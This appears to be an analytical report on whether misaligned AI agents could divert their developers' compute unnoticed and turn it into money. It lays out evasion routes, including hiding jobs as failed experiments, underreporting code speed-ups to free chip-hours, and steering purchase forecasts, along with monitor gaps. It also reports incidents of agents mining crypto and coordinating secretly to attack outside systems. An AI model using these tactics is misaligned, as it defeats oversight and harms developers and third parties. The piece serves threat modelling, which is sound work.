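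The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* uses the same numbers to measure what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wants it to work. OpenAI limited one model but did almost as much training as before. Taking compute away from a single misaligned system would probably have a similar effect, because other AI systems, possibly with the same flaw, would soon be using its chips.

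### How developers assess the risk themselves

Anthropic appears to think that some risk remains despite rationing and records. Its February 2026 risk report lists "persistent rogue internal deployment" among eight ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the same eight. According to METR, Anthropic names factors that reduce each risk, estimates how strong each factor is, and makes four general claims that weigh against sabotage of any kind.

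When Anthropic assessed a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it cut the list to six named risks but kept rogue internal deployment on it. Anthropic would have little reason to keep assessing that risk if it thought its controls ruled it out. It seems closer to a moderate version of the view, in which hidden use of compute is possible but several safeguards together make it less likely.

### What a record of use leaves out

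The main objection is that a scheduler's records attribute a job to a user but do not show what the job is for. If the agent used the job for its own training run, the record would still show the same owner, 64 chips, 24 hours and a cost of about $3,000. Meta's figure of 98% measures only whether a job held the chips, and Choudhury and colleagues point out that chips can be allocated to a job and still do little work.

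The researcher is best placed to notice such a run but may not have time to look. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour. A growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them, on average, than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

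A $3,000 job does not stand out, because one in ten researchers uses more than twice that much inference in a day. Customer prices probably overstate what this inference costs OpenAI. The company also says its figures for coding agents miss some use because its tools change so quickly.

A developer has to watch what its agents do, as well as what they consume, to learn what a job is for. OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. If this worked as intended, the agent's job would run for at most an hour after the problem surfaced and use at most 64 of its 1,536 chip-hours in that time.

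This monitoring answers the objection much better than a usage record does, but it depends on the system detecting the problem. An unapproved training run that resembles ordinary research might not look like a security violation. The answer also depends on which activity is monitored. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Since 7 August, it has also required the monitoring whenever Astra runs with tools, which would include an Astra agent launching jobs for a researcher.

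Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Those resources may not have included compute. But when nobody monitors an agent, a developer has to rely on records designed for billing and planning to find out how the agent used its chips.

Scarcity makes this harder because monitoring also uses compute. OpenAI says its safeguards require a "meaningful" amount, which leaves less for the research they are supposed to protect. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that safety work does not always get priority.

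Rationing offers the least protection against a system that gets its compute by doing good research. An agent that leaves a promising safety measure off its list of experiments stays within its quota, and its usage record is accurate. A shortage of chips might help such an agent, since managers with too few will tend to give them to whoever gets results. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of its agents' output. While that remains true, human control of research probably limits such a system more than any quota does.

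## The view that free compute does not replace money

A third view holds that a large, steady supply of free compute would be useful to a misaligned system but not enough for it to take power from people. This would be true whether the system slipped jobs past its developer's controls or did research good enough to be given the compute. On this view, taking power also requires things that someone outside the company has to sell, lend or do, so the system would still have to raise money, though later than one that started outside with nothing.

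Karnofsky comes close to this view, since he expects even AI systems that run on a company's servers to need property of their own.

### What compute supplies and what it does not

An agent with spare chips can run more copies of a model as workers. The copies can do research, write software, make plans and try to persuade people in writing. The developer's machines are enough for this work because the results are files and text.

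The other needs make a short list:

- hardware that the developer cannot reach
- physical goods
- people hired to act in the world
- legal standing, meaning the ability to own property, sign contracts and hold a bank account

Money buys the first three. It doesn't buy legal standing directly, since an AI system with a million dollars would still need a person or a company to sign on its behalf.

The line between the two groups can move. An AI system can sometimes persuade someone to run an errand for free instead of paying them. A system that breaks into another company's servers doesn't have to rent them.

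The delay in needing money may also matter more than the eventual need. A system that has to raise money at the start must deal with banks, exchanges or customers while it is still weak, and any of them might notice something odd. A system inside a developer could wait until it had done a great deal of research, when raising money might be easy. So even if the third view is right, suspicious payments could be a late warning.

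### What a chip can earn in an hour

An agent with compute but no money could mine cryptocurrency, rent out the chips, or sell the work of a model running on them. A convenient amount for comparing the three is 72,000 chip-hours, which 100 H100s provide in 30 days.

Mining means running calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with new coins. Until recently, an H100 earned almost nothing this way. In April 2026, mining the most profitable coin listed in Kryptex's *NVIDIA H100 80Gb HBM3 GPU* would have earned $594 a year per chip, or about 7 cents an hour. A hundred chips would have earned about $4,900 a month.

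Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched later that month, raised the rate. Its network rewards matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work of training and running AI models, so AI chips are good at it. Basu (2026) calculated in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* that an H100 would mine 2.15 coins an hour, worth $1.63 at the price Basu used of $0.76 a coin.

In early June, MiningBoard's *PearlHash* listed much lower earnings for the same version of the H100, at $8.77 a day after electricity, or about 37 cents an hour. An agent would not pay the electricity bill, but adding it back raises the figure by only about 7 cents an hour. Both sources imply nearly the same mining speed for the chip, but the reward for a given amount of mining is about four times higher in Basu's calculation.

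Basu's own mining suggests that the lower figure is closer to what a miner would collect. Basu spent about $5.70 renting RTX 3090s, a consumer chip, at 17 to 28 cents an hour. By the preprint's estimates, that much chip time should have produced five to nine coins, but the mining pool, a group of miners who share their rewards, paid out 1.25. Some of the shortfall may be rewards the pool had not yet paid.

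Renting out the chips should bring in more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for Akash, a marketplace where people rent chips, found that most on-demand prices fell between $2 and $7 an hour, and cited a market median of $3.39. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents increased 40% as demand for AI models rose sharply. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that rents increased 35% for the H100 and 120% for the newer B200 between January and October 2026. A frontier developer is likely to have many B200s.

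These are the prices customers pay, and the supplier may receive much less. In late August, MiningBoard put the best rental income from one version of the H100 at $21.16 a day, or 88 cents an hour. Fees and idle hours could explain part of the gap between what customers pay and what suppliers receive. Rental income was still about two and a half times what the same chip earned from mining. Since June, the chip's mining income had fallen by about a fifth and its rental income had risen by 15%.

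The income from selling a model's output is harder to estimate because it depends on the model, the price customers will pay and how efficiently the software uses the chip. A SemiAnalysis benchmark, for example, replays real coding-agent sessions in which the server reuses stored results for most of each request.

Gross margins give a rough estimate of revenue per chip-hour. Epoch AI considered margins of 40% to 80% when it estimated Anthropic's sales through cloud companies. If chips at $2 an hour are the only serving cost, those margins imply revenue of $3.33 to $10 per chip-hour.

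Anthropic's accounts suggest that the lower end is realistic for an established company. The Tribune reported revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.70 for every dollar spent on compute and infrastructure. If a chip-hour costs $2, that is $3.40 of revenue per chip-hour, even though much of the compute went to research rather than customers.

| Use of the chips | Income per chip-hour | 100 chips for 30 days |
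|---|---|---|
| Mining the best older coin | $0.07 | $4,900 |
| Mining Pearl, low estimate | $0.37 | $26,000 |
| Mining Pearl, high estimate | $1.63 | $118,000 |
| Renting out, estimate of supplier's income | $0.88 | $63,000 |
| Renting out at the median market price | $3.39 | $244,000 |
| Selling a frontier model's output | $3.33–$10 | $240,000–$720,000 |

### Why mining usually earns least

A mining network pays out a roughly fixed number of coins a day, however many chips are mining. When mining is profitable, more people join and each chip's share falls. This happened to the cryptocurrency Pearl within weeks of its launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026). Miners rented chips from cloud services to join, and the estimated daily revenue of an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer chip, fell from $33.80 to $17.19.

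Because miners can rent chips, mining income tends towards the cost of the cheapest suitable hardware. Basu estimated that the Pearl network took in $1.63 million a day and cost $1.54 million a day to run, which left a margin of about 6%.

Mining also wastes much of what makes an H100 expensive. The chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which customers will pay for if they want to run a large model, but mining earns nothing extra for it. When Basu measured mining on two other chips, it used less than 4 gigabytes. The preprint estimates a 67% return from mining on an RTX 3060 Ti rented for 10 cents an hour, compared with 9% on an H100 rented for $1.50.

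Mining can still temporarily earn more than it costs to rent the chips. Basu's estimate of $1.63 is slightly above $1.47, the lowest H100 rent on one marketplace at the end of May. When Pearl's price briefly reached $1.70 that month, every type of chip in the preprint earned two to three times its rent.

The price has since been higher. InsideBitcoins' *Pearl Price, Chart & Market Cap* listed a coin called Pearl at $2.05 on 23 October, and EconoTimes' *Pearl Leads Listed Crypto Gainers With an 8.45% Rise to $1.79* (2026) reported $1.79 on 7 November. Both use a different ticker symbol from Basu's, but this is probably the same coin, because the 355 million coins in circulation in October are close to what Pearl's network would have produced since April at the rate Basu reports. A high price helps a miner only until others respond to it.

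An agent with many chips would also drive down its own income per chip. Suppose it took 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 17,000 H100-equivalents, and mined Pearl under the conditions Basu describes. It would add about 40% to the network's total computing power and receive roughly 29% of the coins. Its income per chip-hour would fall from $1.63 to about $1.16. Selling about $470,000 worth of coins every day could reduce that further, since trading in the coin on 23 October totalled only $8.8 million.

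If the agent wanted money to rent hardware outside the developer's control, it would lose much of its compute in the exchange. At a rental price of $3.39 an hour per H100, 100 chips mining Pearl inside the company would earn enough to rent about 48 H100s elsewhere on the high estimate and about 11 on the low one.

### Getting the income out of the company

All these figures apply only if the agent can collect what it earns. The income has to leave the developer's network and reach an account that somebody holds, which is difficult for a different reason with each method.

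Mining is the easiest to start because it needs no customers. An agent at the Chinese technology company Alibaba has already mined cryptocurrency on its developer's chips. But mining software has to communicate with a pool on the internet, so it cannot work on a cluster that blocks such connections. The pool sends the coins to a digital wallet controlled by whoever has its secret key. An AI system could hold the key without a person's help, but if the only copy were on the developer's machines, the system could lose the money when it lost access to them.

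The coins then have to be exchanged for something a supplier will accept. Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that Pearl traded only on minor exchanges with few buyers, so a large sale would push the price down. Exchanges and banks commonly ask who an account holder is, and an AI system can't truthfully give a legal identity of its own. It would need a person or company to hold the account, or would have to deceive whoever checks.

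Renting out the chips pays better but requires the agent to give an outside customer access to the developer's systems. The customer has to load software and stay connected for hours or days, and the agent would have to keep that connection open without the security team noticing. The cloud partner that owns the hardware might notice the customer too. The agent would also need an account with a rental marketplace to receive payment.

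Selling model output moves very little data, because the product is mostly text or code. The difficulty is finding customers and getting paid. Companies pay Anthropic's prices partly for its reputation, its support and a contract they can enforce, none of which an anonymous seller could offer. Middlemen also take a share. Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies keep 20% to 40% of the revenue when they sell access to Claude, and an unknown seller would probably have to accept worse terms. A customer who recognised an unreleased model might also tell its developer.

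The rates in the table are therefore closer to upper limits than to forecasts of what an agent would earn. Selling output has the highest rate, but the agent would have to secretly run something like a business.

### Spending the developer's money

A system that can direct its developer's staff, budgets and suppliers doesn't need to convert compute into money. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 similarly uses OpenBrain's own training run to shape its successor.

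An agent with a small influence over a developer's short-notice compute purchases would control far more resources than one with a secret mining operation. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-notice compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $54 million a day. On the high estimate, 100 chips mining Pearl for a month would earn what Anthropic spent on this compute every three minutes.

The developer can also provide most of what compute can't. It has legal standing, employs people and buys physical goods, and its suppliers already trust it to pay. If an agent managing a hardware project ordered equipment for another purpose, the supplier would deliver it and bill the developer, so the agent would not need to pay from an account of its own.

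The reply is weakest for hardware outside the developer's control. An agent can order more cloud capacity on the developer's account, but the developer can then cut off the agent's access to it. Employees and contractors who believe they are working for the company may stop when they learn what their work is for. A system could still use money in a separate wallet after a break with its developer. The third view's strongest point is that a system needs its own funds mainly for the time after its developer turns against it.

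### How much depends on human approval

If a person must approve every purchase and understands what it is for, an AI system can influence spending but not control it. It has to convince the approver that the purchase would benefit the company. Even OpenAI's Superalignment team failed to get the extra compute it asked for.

Human approval is probably most strictly required for the largest purchases, such as OpenAI's long-term contracts for compute. An agent might draft the case for such a contract, but people at the developer and the cloud company would presumably negotiate and sign it. Both companies would have reasons to ask what the capacity was for.

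Small purchases are easier to delegate. If a developer let an agent spend up to $1,000 at a time without review, the agent would need 118 purchases at that limit to match the high estimate for a month of mining on 100 chips. The agent would not have to sell coins, but each purchase would leave an invoice, and a monthly budget could stop it long before the 118th. A per-purchase limit without a cap on total spending would offer much less protection.

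The harder case is a purchase that a person approves but cannot judge. A manager with dozens of requests from agents may check the price and read the reason the agent wrote. The approval then shows only that the request seemed plausible. The agent can also use its free compute to strengthen the request, by running copies that gather supporting evidence and anticipate the manager's objections. Free compute can therefore help an agent obtain money without selling anything.

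The agent might not have to make the request. Someone has to estimate how much short-notice capacity Anthropic will need. Agents that wrote the forecasting software or ran the experiments that created the demand could influence the size of an order before it reached the person who signs it. That person could refuse, but would need an independent estimate of the company's needs to know the order was too large.

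## How much compute could be used without being noticed

The three views differ first on how much unaccounted compute a developer has. Unaccounted compute is compute, either in use or idle but usable, whose use no responsible person has approved or would notice. If there is a lot of it, a misaligned system starts with a steady supply of compute beyond what people knowingly give it. If there is almost none, the system has only what it is knowingly given. The size of the whole fleet matters much less, because most machines have a planned use and someone waiting for the results.

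### A worked estimate

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 1.743 million H100-equivalents. If roughly half go to research, as in 2025, the research fleet is about 870,000. Outsiders don't know what share of this fleet is unaccounted for, so 1% and 0.1% are only trial values. One percent is about 8,700 H100-equivalents, which would cost an outsider $153 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each. At 0.1%, the figures are about 870 H100-equivalents and $15 million a year.

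The $2 price is now too low. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions at specialist AI cloud companies was $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53 in a sample of 36 listings from 34 providers.

OpenAI also has many newer chips, which rent for more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November. If a B200 does about as much work as a GB200, which Epoch AI counts as 2.53 H100s, this price works out to about $3.76 an hour per H100-equivalent.

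| Price per H100-equivalent per hour | 1% of research compute, per year | 0.1%, per year | 0.1%, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (older assumption) | $153 million | $15 million | $42,000 |
| $2.74 (H100 transactions) | $209 million | $21 million | $57,000 |
| $3.53 (H100 median advertised price) | $269 million | $27 million | $74,000 |
| $3.76 (from the B200 price) | $287 million | $29 million | $79,000 |

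The choice of price can nearly double the result. Epoch AI's uncertainty about the size of OpenAI's fleet has a similar effect, with 0.1% of the fleet ranging from about 630 to 1,090 H100-equivalents. The fleet has also grown since December 2025. But the trial share matters most, because raising it from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the result by ten, and neither value comes from a measurement.

Even the transaction price may overstate what the compute is worth to an agent, because an agent running low-priority jobs inside a developer would have something closer to interruptible capacity than on-demand capacity. A supplier can take interruptible capacity back at any time, so it usually costs less. S&P Global Energy lists the two separately in the daily US prices it has begun publishing for renting AI chips.

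### What 870 chips could do

Neither amount would be enough to train a new frontier model quickly. Epoch AI says that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, which is several years old. If "dozens" means 24 to 60, each run would use roughly 17,000 to 42,000 H100-equivalents. The 1% share would provide a fifth to a half of that. With the 0.1% share, a run would take 20 to 50 times as long as it would with the full hardware.

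Small experiments use far less compute. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, trained models to test them and shared their findings on a forum. Their score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers.

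Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute and model access, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At $2.74 per chip-hour, 870 H100-equivalents provide about $2,400 of compute an hour, so every seven and a half hours they provide compute worth about as much as the whole project cost.

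These agents worked with small open models, the larger with about 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. A misaligned system could therefore test many ideas in secret, but finding out which ones work on its developer's best models might require much larger experiments, which would be harder to hide.

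### Comparison with approved use

The 0.1% share would not look large next to what OpenAI's heaviest users consume. One in ten of its researchers uses more than $7,000 of inference a day at customer prices. At $2 per chip-hour, the share is worth about $42,000 a day, as much as six researchers using $7,000 each. At $2.74 per chip-hour, it is worth as much as about eight.

This comparison makes the share look smaller than it is, because customers pay more than it costs to run the chips. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI does not disclose that cost. If OpenAI's gross margin were 40% to 80%, the range Epoch AI considered for Anthropic, $7,000 of inference would cost it $1,400 to $4,200. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the 0.1% share would then equal the compute used by 14 to 41 heavy users.

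Whether anyone would notice the equivalent of 14 to 41 extra heavy users depends partly on the size of the research organisation. Assuming it had 1,000 people, about 100 would already be heavy users. Someone watching the totals in a stable organisation would probably notice the increase.

But use of agents at OpenAI has not been stable. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described a company chart in which the median researcher's daily use rose from about $50 in April to $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Most of the rise came after late July. Willison's best guess was that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, an approved change of model quadrupled the median within weeks. An alarm set at twice July's normal use would have gone off for half the company's researchers.

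The agents also produce more work than their users can follow closely. At 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, an OpenAI researcher who spent the whole day watching would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that the top 1% of the company's daily users were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026. In an eight-hour day, such a user would have less than eight minutes per hour of agent work.

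Colleagues may also see less of each other's jobs than they used to. OpenAI reports that several teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments had fewer visitors in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. OpenAI's staff say the agents are good at this troubleshooting. When a researcher took a strange job to office hours, an engineer from another team would look at it and might ask what it was for. That accidental check is lost when an agent fixes the job in a private session.

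In the six months before OpenAI published its figures, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But an intervention could be anything from a careful review to a one-line answer, and many successful tasks had none.

### Idle machines and failed jobs

Research clusters can have a lot of slack. The 2019 study of shared GPU clusters cited earlier covered 96,260 jobs run over 75 days in late 2017 on Philly, a Microsoft cluster. On average, a GPU was busy only about 52% of the time that a job held it. About 30% of the jobs failed or were stopped early by users, and these jobs took up about 55% of the GPU time.

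Chips in later clusters were busier. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) examined six months of jobs from 2023 at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The lab's two clusters, together called Acme, had 4,704 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Median utilisation was 97% in one cluster and 99% in the other. But about 40% of the jobs failed, and completed jobs accounted for only 20% to 30% of the chip time. Most of the rest went to jobs that users cancelled, many of which were large training runs.

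*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024) studied two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s between them. Over 11 months, jobs held 83% of the capacity of one and 85% of the other, which left an average of nearly 4,000 chips without a job. Under another Meta scheduler, MAST, jobs held 98% of the available time.

Large final training runs probably have the least slack. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan et al., 2025) reports that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on productive training.

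The Meta figures imply that between 2% and 17% of a cluster may have no job at a given moment. In a research fleet the size of OpenAI's, that would be roughly 17,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the 1% share. Frontier developers in 2026 may have less idle capacity, because they are short of compute and their agents can restart an experiment that fails overnight, when a researcher would have left the chips idle until morning.

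An agent could also hide its compute use among failed jobs. If four jobs in ten fail, a researcher has little reason to investigate one more, so the agent could run a job for its own purposes and report it as a failed experiment.

A single fault can also make many jobs fail. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, and found the cause, an obscure debugging flag, in about two hours. Anthropic presents this as an example of Claude's skill, and nothing in the account suggests misuse.

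But it indicates roughly how many jobs a frontier developer runs. The 0.1% share is about 14 jobs of 64 chips each, and the 1% share is about 136. Either number would be hard to notice among tens of thousands. The story also shows why an engineer in a hurry might give an agent broad access. During those two hours, an extra job would have looked like another test.

### Why idle chips may not be usable

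An agent could use only a small part of the idle capacity. Idle chips are often scattered across a cluster. If 64 servers have one free chip each, a job that needs eight complete servers still can't start. Some chips are idle because they are faulty, and operators keep others as spares so that a large run can resume quickly after a breakdown. Many are free only for the few minutes between jobs.

Machines that serve customers may be quiet at night, but an agent with permission to use only a research cluster can't launch jobs on them. Even with access, it might lose the machines as soon as customer demand rose in the morning. The agent's data may also be in a different region from the machines, and copying a large dataset takes time and leaves its own record.

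Chips that already have a job are even harder to use. A chip that is busy 52% of the time may spend the rest waiting for data or for other chips, often for less than a second at a time. The job also keeps its data in the chip's memory while it waits. A second program would have to fit into the remaining memory and would probably slow the original job, which the job's owner might notice.

An agent could get around these problems by making a job it already runs more efficient and using the compute this frees. Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

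Suppose an agent has a job that takes 24 hours on 64 chips. The agent makes the code twice as fast but tells the researcher that the speed-up is 20%. The researcher now expects the job to take 20 hours, but it needs only 12, so the agent gains eight hours on 64 chips. That is 512 chip-hours, worth about $1,400 at $2.74 per chip-hour. The scheduler's records would match what the researcher expected.

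This would be harder with important code, which engineers have usually optimised already. The test code leaves a lot of room for improvement, as the 52-fold result shows. Another engineer or agent working on the same code might also discover how fast it really runs. The method is most plausible for short-lived experimental code that nobody else will read.

### How much of the agents' work people see

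About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Thirty more would increase that number by 0.1%. If each agent cost $22.50 an hour, like those in the weak-to-strong experiment, the total would be about $16 million a day, or roughly 15% of Anthropic's average daily spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The real figure is probably lower, because that experiment's cost included training many small models.

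An automated monitor screens every action before these agents carry it out. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or more than 21,000. If the monitor could reliably recognise unapproved use of compute, an agent on this platform could use almost none without approval, however many chips were idle.

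It is hard to know whether a monitor could notice compute use that the researcher didn't ask for, since it would have to compare each job with the researcher's request.

Anthropic has another automated monitor that reviews agents' work afterwards, when more context is available. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Thirty thousand agents working around the clock put in about 5 million hours a week, so people see about one case for every 100,000 hours of agent work.

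*Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that this monitor flags one or two cases in every 1,000. If those cases are the same transcripts, the monitor examines 50 to 100 million a week, and people see roughly one in every one to two million. The calculation is shaky because it implies only a few decisions per transcript, and the two figures may cover different sets of agents.

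A small number of escalated cases could mean that there was little to find or that the monitors missed things. Having people read a random sample of the transcripts the monitors cleared would be one way to tell which.

People also see agents' work in their normal work. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. That person might read every script or only the final summary. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

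Anthropic calculated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research that AI systems carried out. Soni notes that Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Sorting compute into such broad categories would be unlikely to reveal a 0.1% diversion, because it would be a sixtieth of the 6% safety share and an agent's own experiment could easily end up in either category.

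The plausible range is therefore wide. At the low end, monitoring detects misuse and an agent gets almost nothing beyond its own reasoning. Where a developer relies mainly on usage records, a 64-chip job could probably go unnoticed. Several hundred H100-equivalents at once seem possible if the jobs belong to many users, though this would require cooperating agents or one agent with access to many accounts. The 1% share is much less plausible as a permanent supply, because about 136 jobs of 64 chips each would have to keep running while teams competed for the same chips. An agent might still get several thousand chips for a few hours.

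Knowing what share of internal agent use people review would narrow this range the most. The closest figure is Anthropic's 50 cases a week, which excludes everything researchers check for themselves.

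## What incidents show about AI systems misusing their developers' compute

Actual cases of misuse are another way to judge how much compute an AI system can take unnoticed. In one case, an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team was training reportedly mined cryptocurrency on the team's chips. In another, agents that OpenAI was training and testing exchanged unauthorised messages for weeks, then broke into another company's systems and OpenAI's research machines. The cases differ in whose compute the agents used, how they came to use it, how long the misuse lasted, who noticed and what the agents were apparently trying to do.

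### Mining on Alibaba's training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report on ROME, an open-source agent built mainly for software work. It mostly covers training methods, but a short passage on safety data describes the mining.

During training, the agent worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to contain its actions. The team's system could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and set network access rules for each one.

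Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI agent. The violations included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team training the agent first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the commands responsible.

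According to the paper, the agent opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. It also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training, "quietly diverting compute away from training" and raising costs. The prompts included no instruction to do either, and the tasks didn't require it.

If this account is right, the agent repurposed its developer's compute and did not have to obtain new machines. The team says the first warning came from the firewall, not from the training curves. Records of chip utilization would not necessarily have helped, because a chip that is mining registers as busy.

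*Let It Flow* also explains that most attempts at a task finish quickly while a few run very long, which leaves many of the training system's GPUs underused until the long attempts finish. The team wrote software to reassign GPUs during these periods. The paper doesn't connect these periods to the mining, but a small extra job would slow training least during them.

The firewall could catch the agent because mining needs an outside connection. An agent running a secret experiment on the same chips could keep all its traffic inside the cluster. The case therefore shows that a firewall can expose an attempt to earn money from a developer's compute, but not that Alibaba would have noticed other unapproved uses.

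### The dispute over the cause

The story drew little attention until Axios reported it in March 2026 in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, claimed the agent had concluded that money would help it complete its task. The paper doesn't give this motive. It calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use", which could mean that the agent wanted money as a means to something else, or that the mining was a by-product of training.

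The paper's account of the incident doesn't say that mining improved any score. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a way to achieve a high score, but also says the trigger is unclear.

Commenters on the LessWrong post discussed several other explanations. An outsider might have planted instructions that led the agent to mine cryptocurrency for them, or an employee might have used the agent to mine. The authors might also have misread their logs or made the story up. One commenter doubted that competent researchers would overlook an intruder or a colleague, but another found that easy to imagine. The logs, as the paper describes them, do not show which explanation is right. Even if an outsider planted the instructions, the agent would still have run the commands itself.

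The agent that did the mining may not have been ROME. The paper attributes the mining to reinforcement learning, but describes it in a section about preparing training data. At that stage, stronger "teacher" models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, produced examples for ROME to learn from, and one of them may have done the mining.

Another comment quotes what it presents as a follow-up from Alibaba. In this version, the model was asked to audit the security of a server with abnormal processor use, and it simulated a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". The quotation is second-hand and may be inaccurate. If it is accurate, the agent was staging evidence for an exercise rather than mining for money. Training runs often repeat tasks, so a single audit task could have set off alerts repeatedly, and an audit could also explain the probing of the internal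 network. The explanation fits less well with the paper's claim that the agent used GPUs and raised costs, because simulating a miner doesn't require any actual mining.

Some readers also became suspicious when AI-text detectors flagged the passage. That is weak evidence against the story, since researchers can use a language model to write up something that really happened.

The account of the incident omits the logs and any description of the task, as well as how many chips were involved, for how long, and how much cryptocurrency they produced. It also omits the address of the digital wallet that would have received the coins, and that address might help most in determining the cause. A wallet that the agent created during the episode would point to the agent, an address known from earlier attacks would point to an intruder, and a made-up address would suggest a simulation.

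The paper is therefore reasonable evidence that traffic resembling mining left a developer's training servers while an agent was running code, but poor evidence that an AI system decided to raise money. If the agent did decide this, the case would support the third view, because a system with free compute would have chosen to turn it into something it could spend elsewhere.

### How OpenAI's agents began working together

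The OpenAI case is much better documented. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August 2026, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes, and they were not supposed to communicate, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. While trying to reach them, it happened to leave a file on the package server. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing file of protein data. It guessed that other agents might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

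Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using it to reach the internet.

A month later, agents gained administrator rights over the server during tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. Their activity became so heavy that the server failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day.

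From then until 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the main driver was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this model powered about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the other 5%.

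### The compute the agents used

OpenAI had assigned the agents on the board most of the compute they misused. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with inference budgets large enough to run for many days. Each budget was meant for an assigned task, but the agents on the board used much of theirs on joint projects that OpenAI hadn't approved. If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 50,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 2% to 6% of them.

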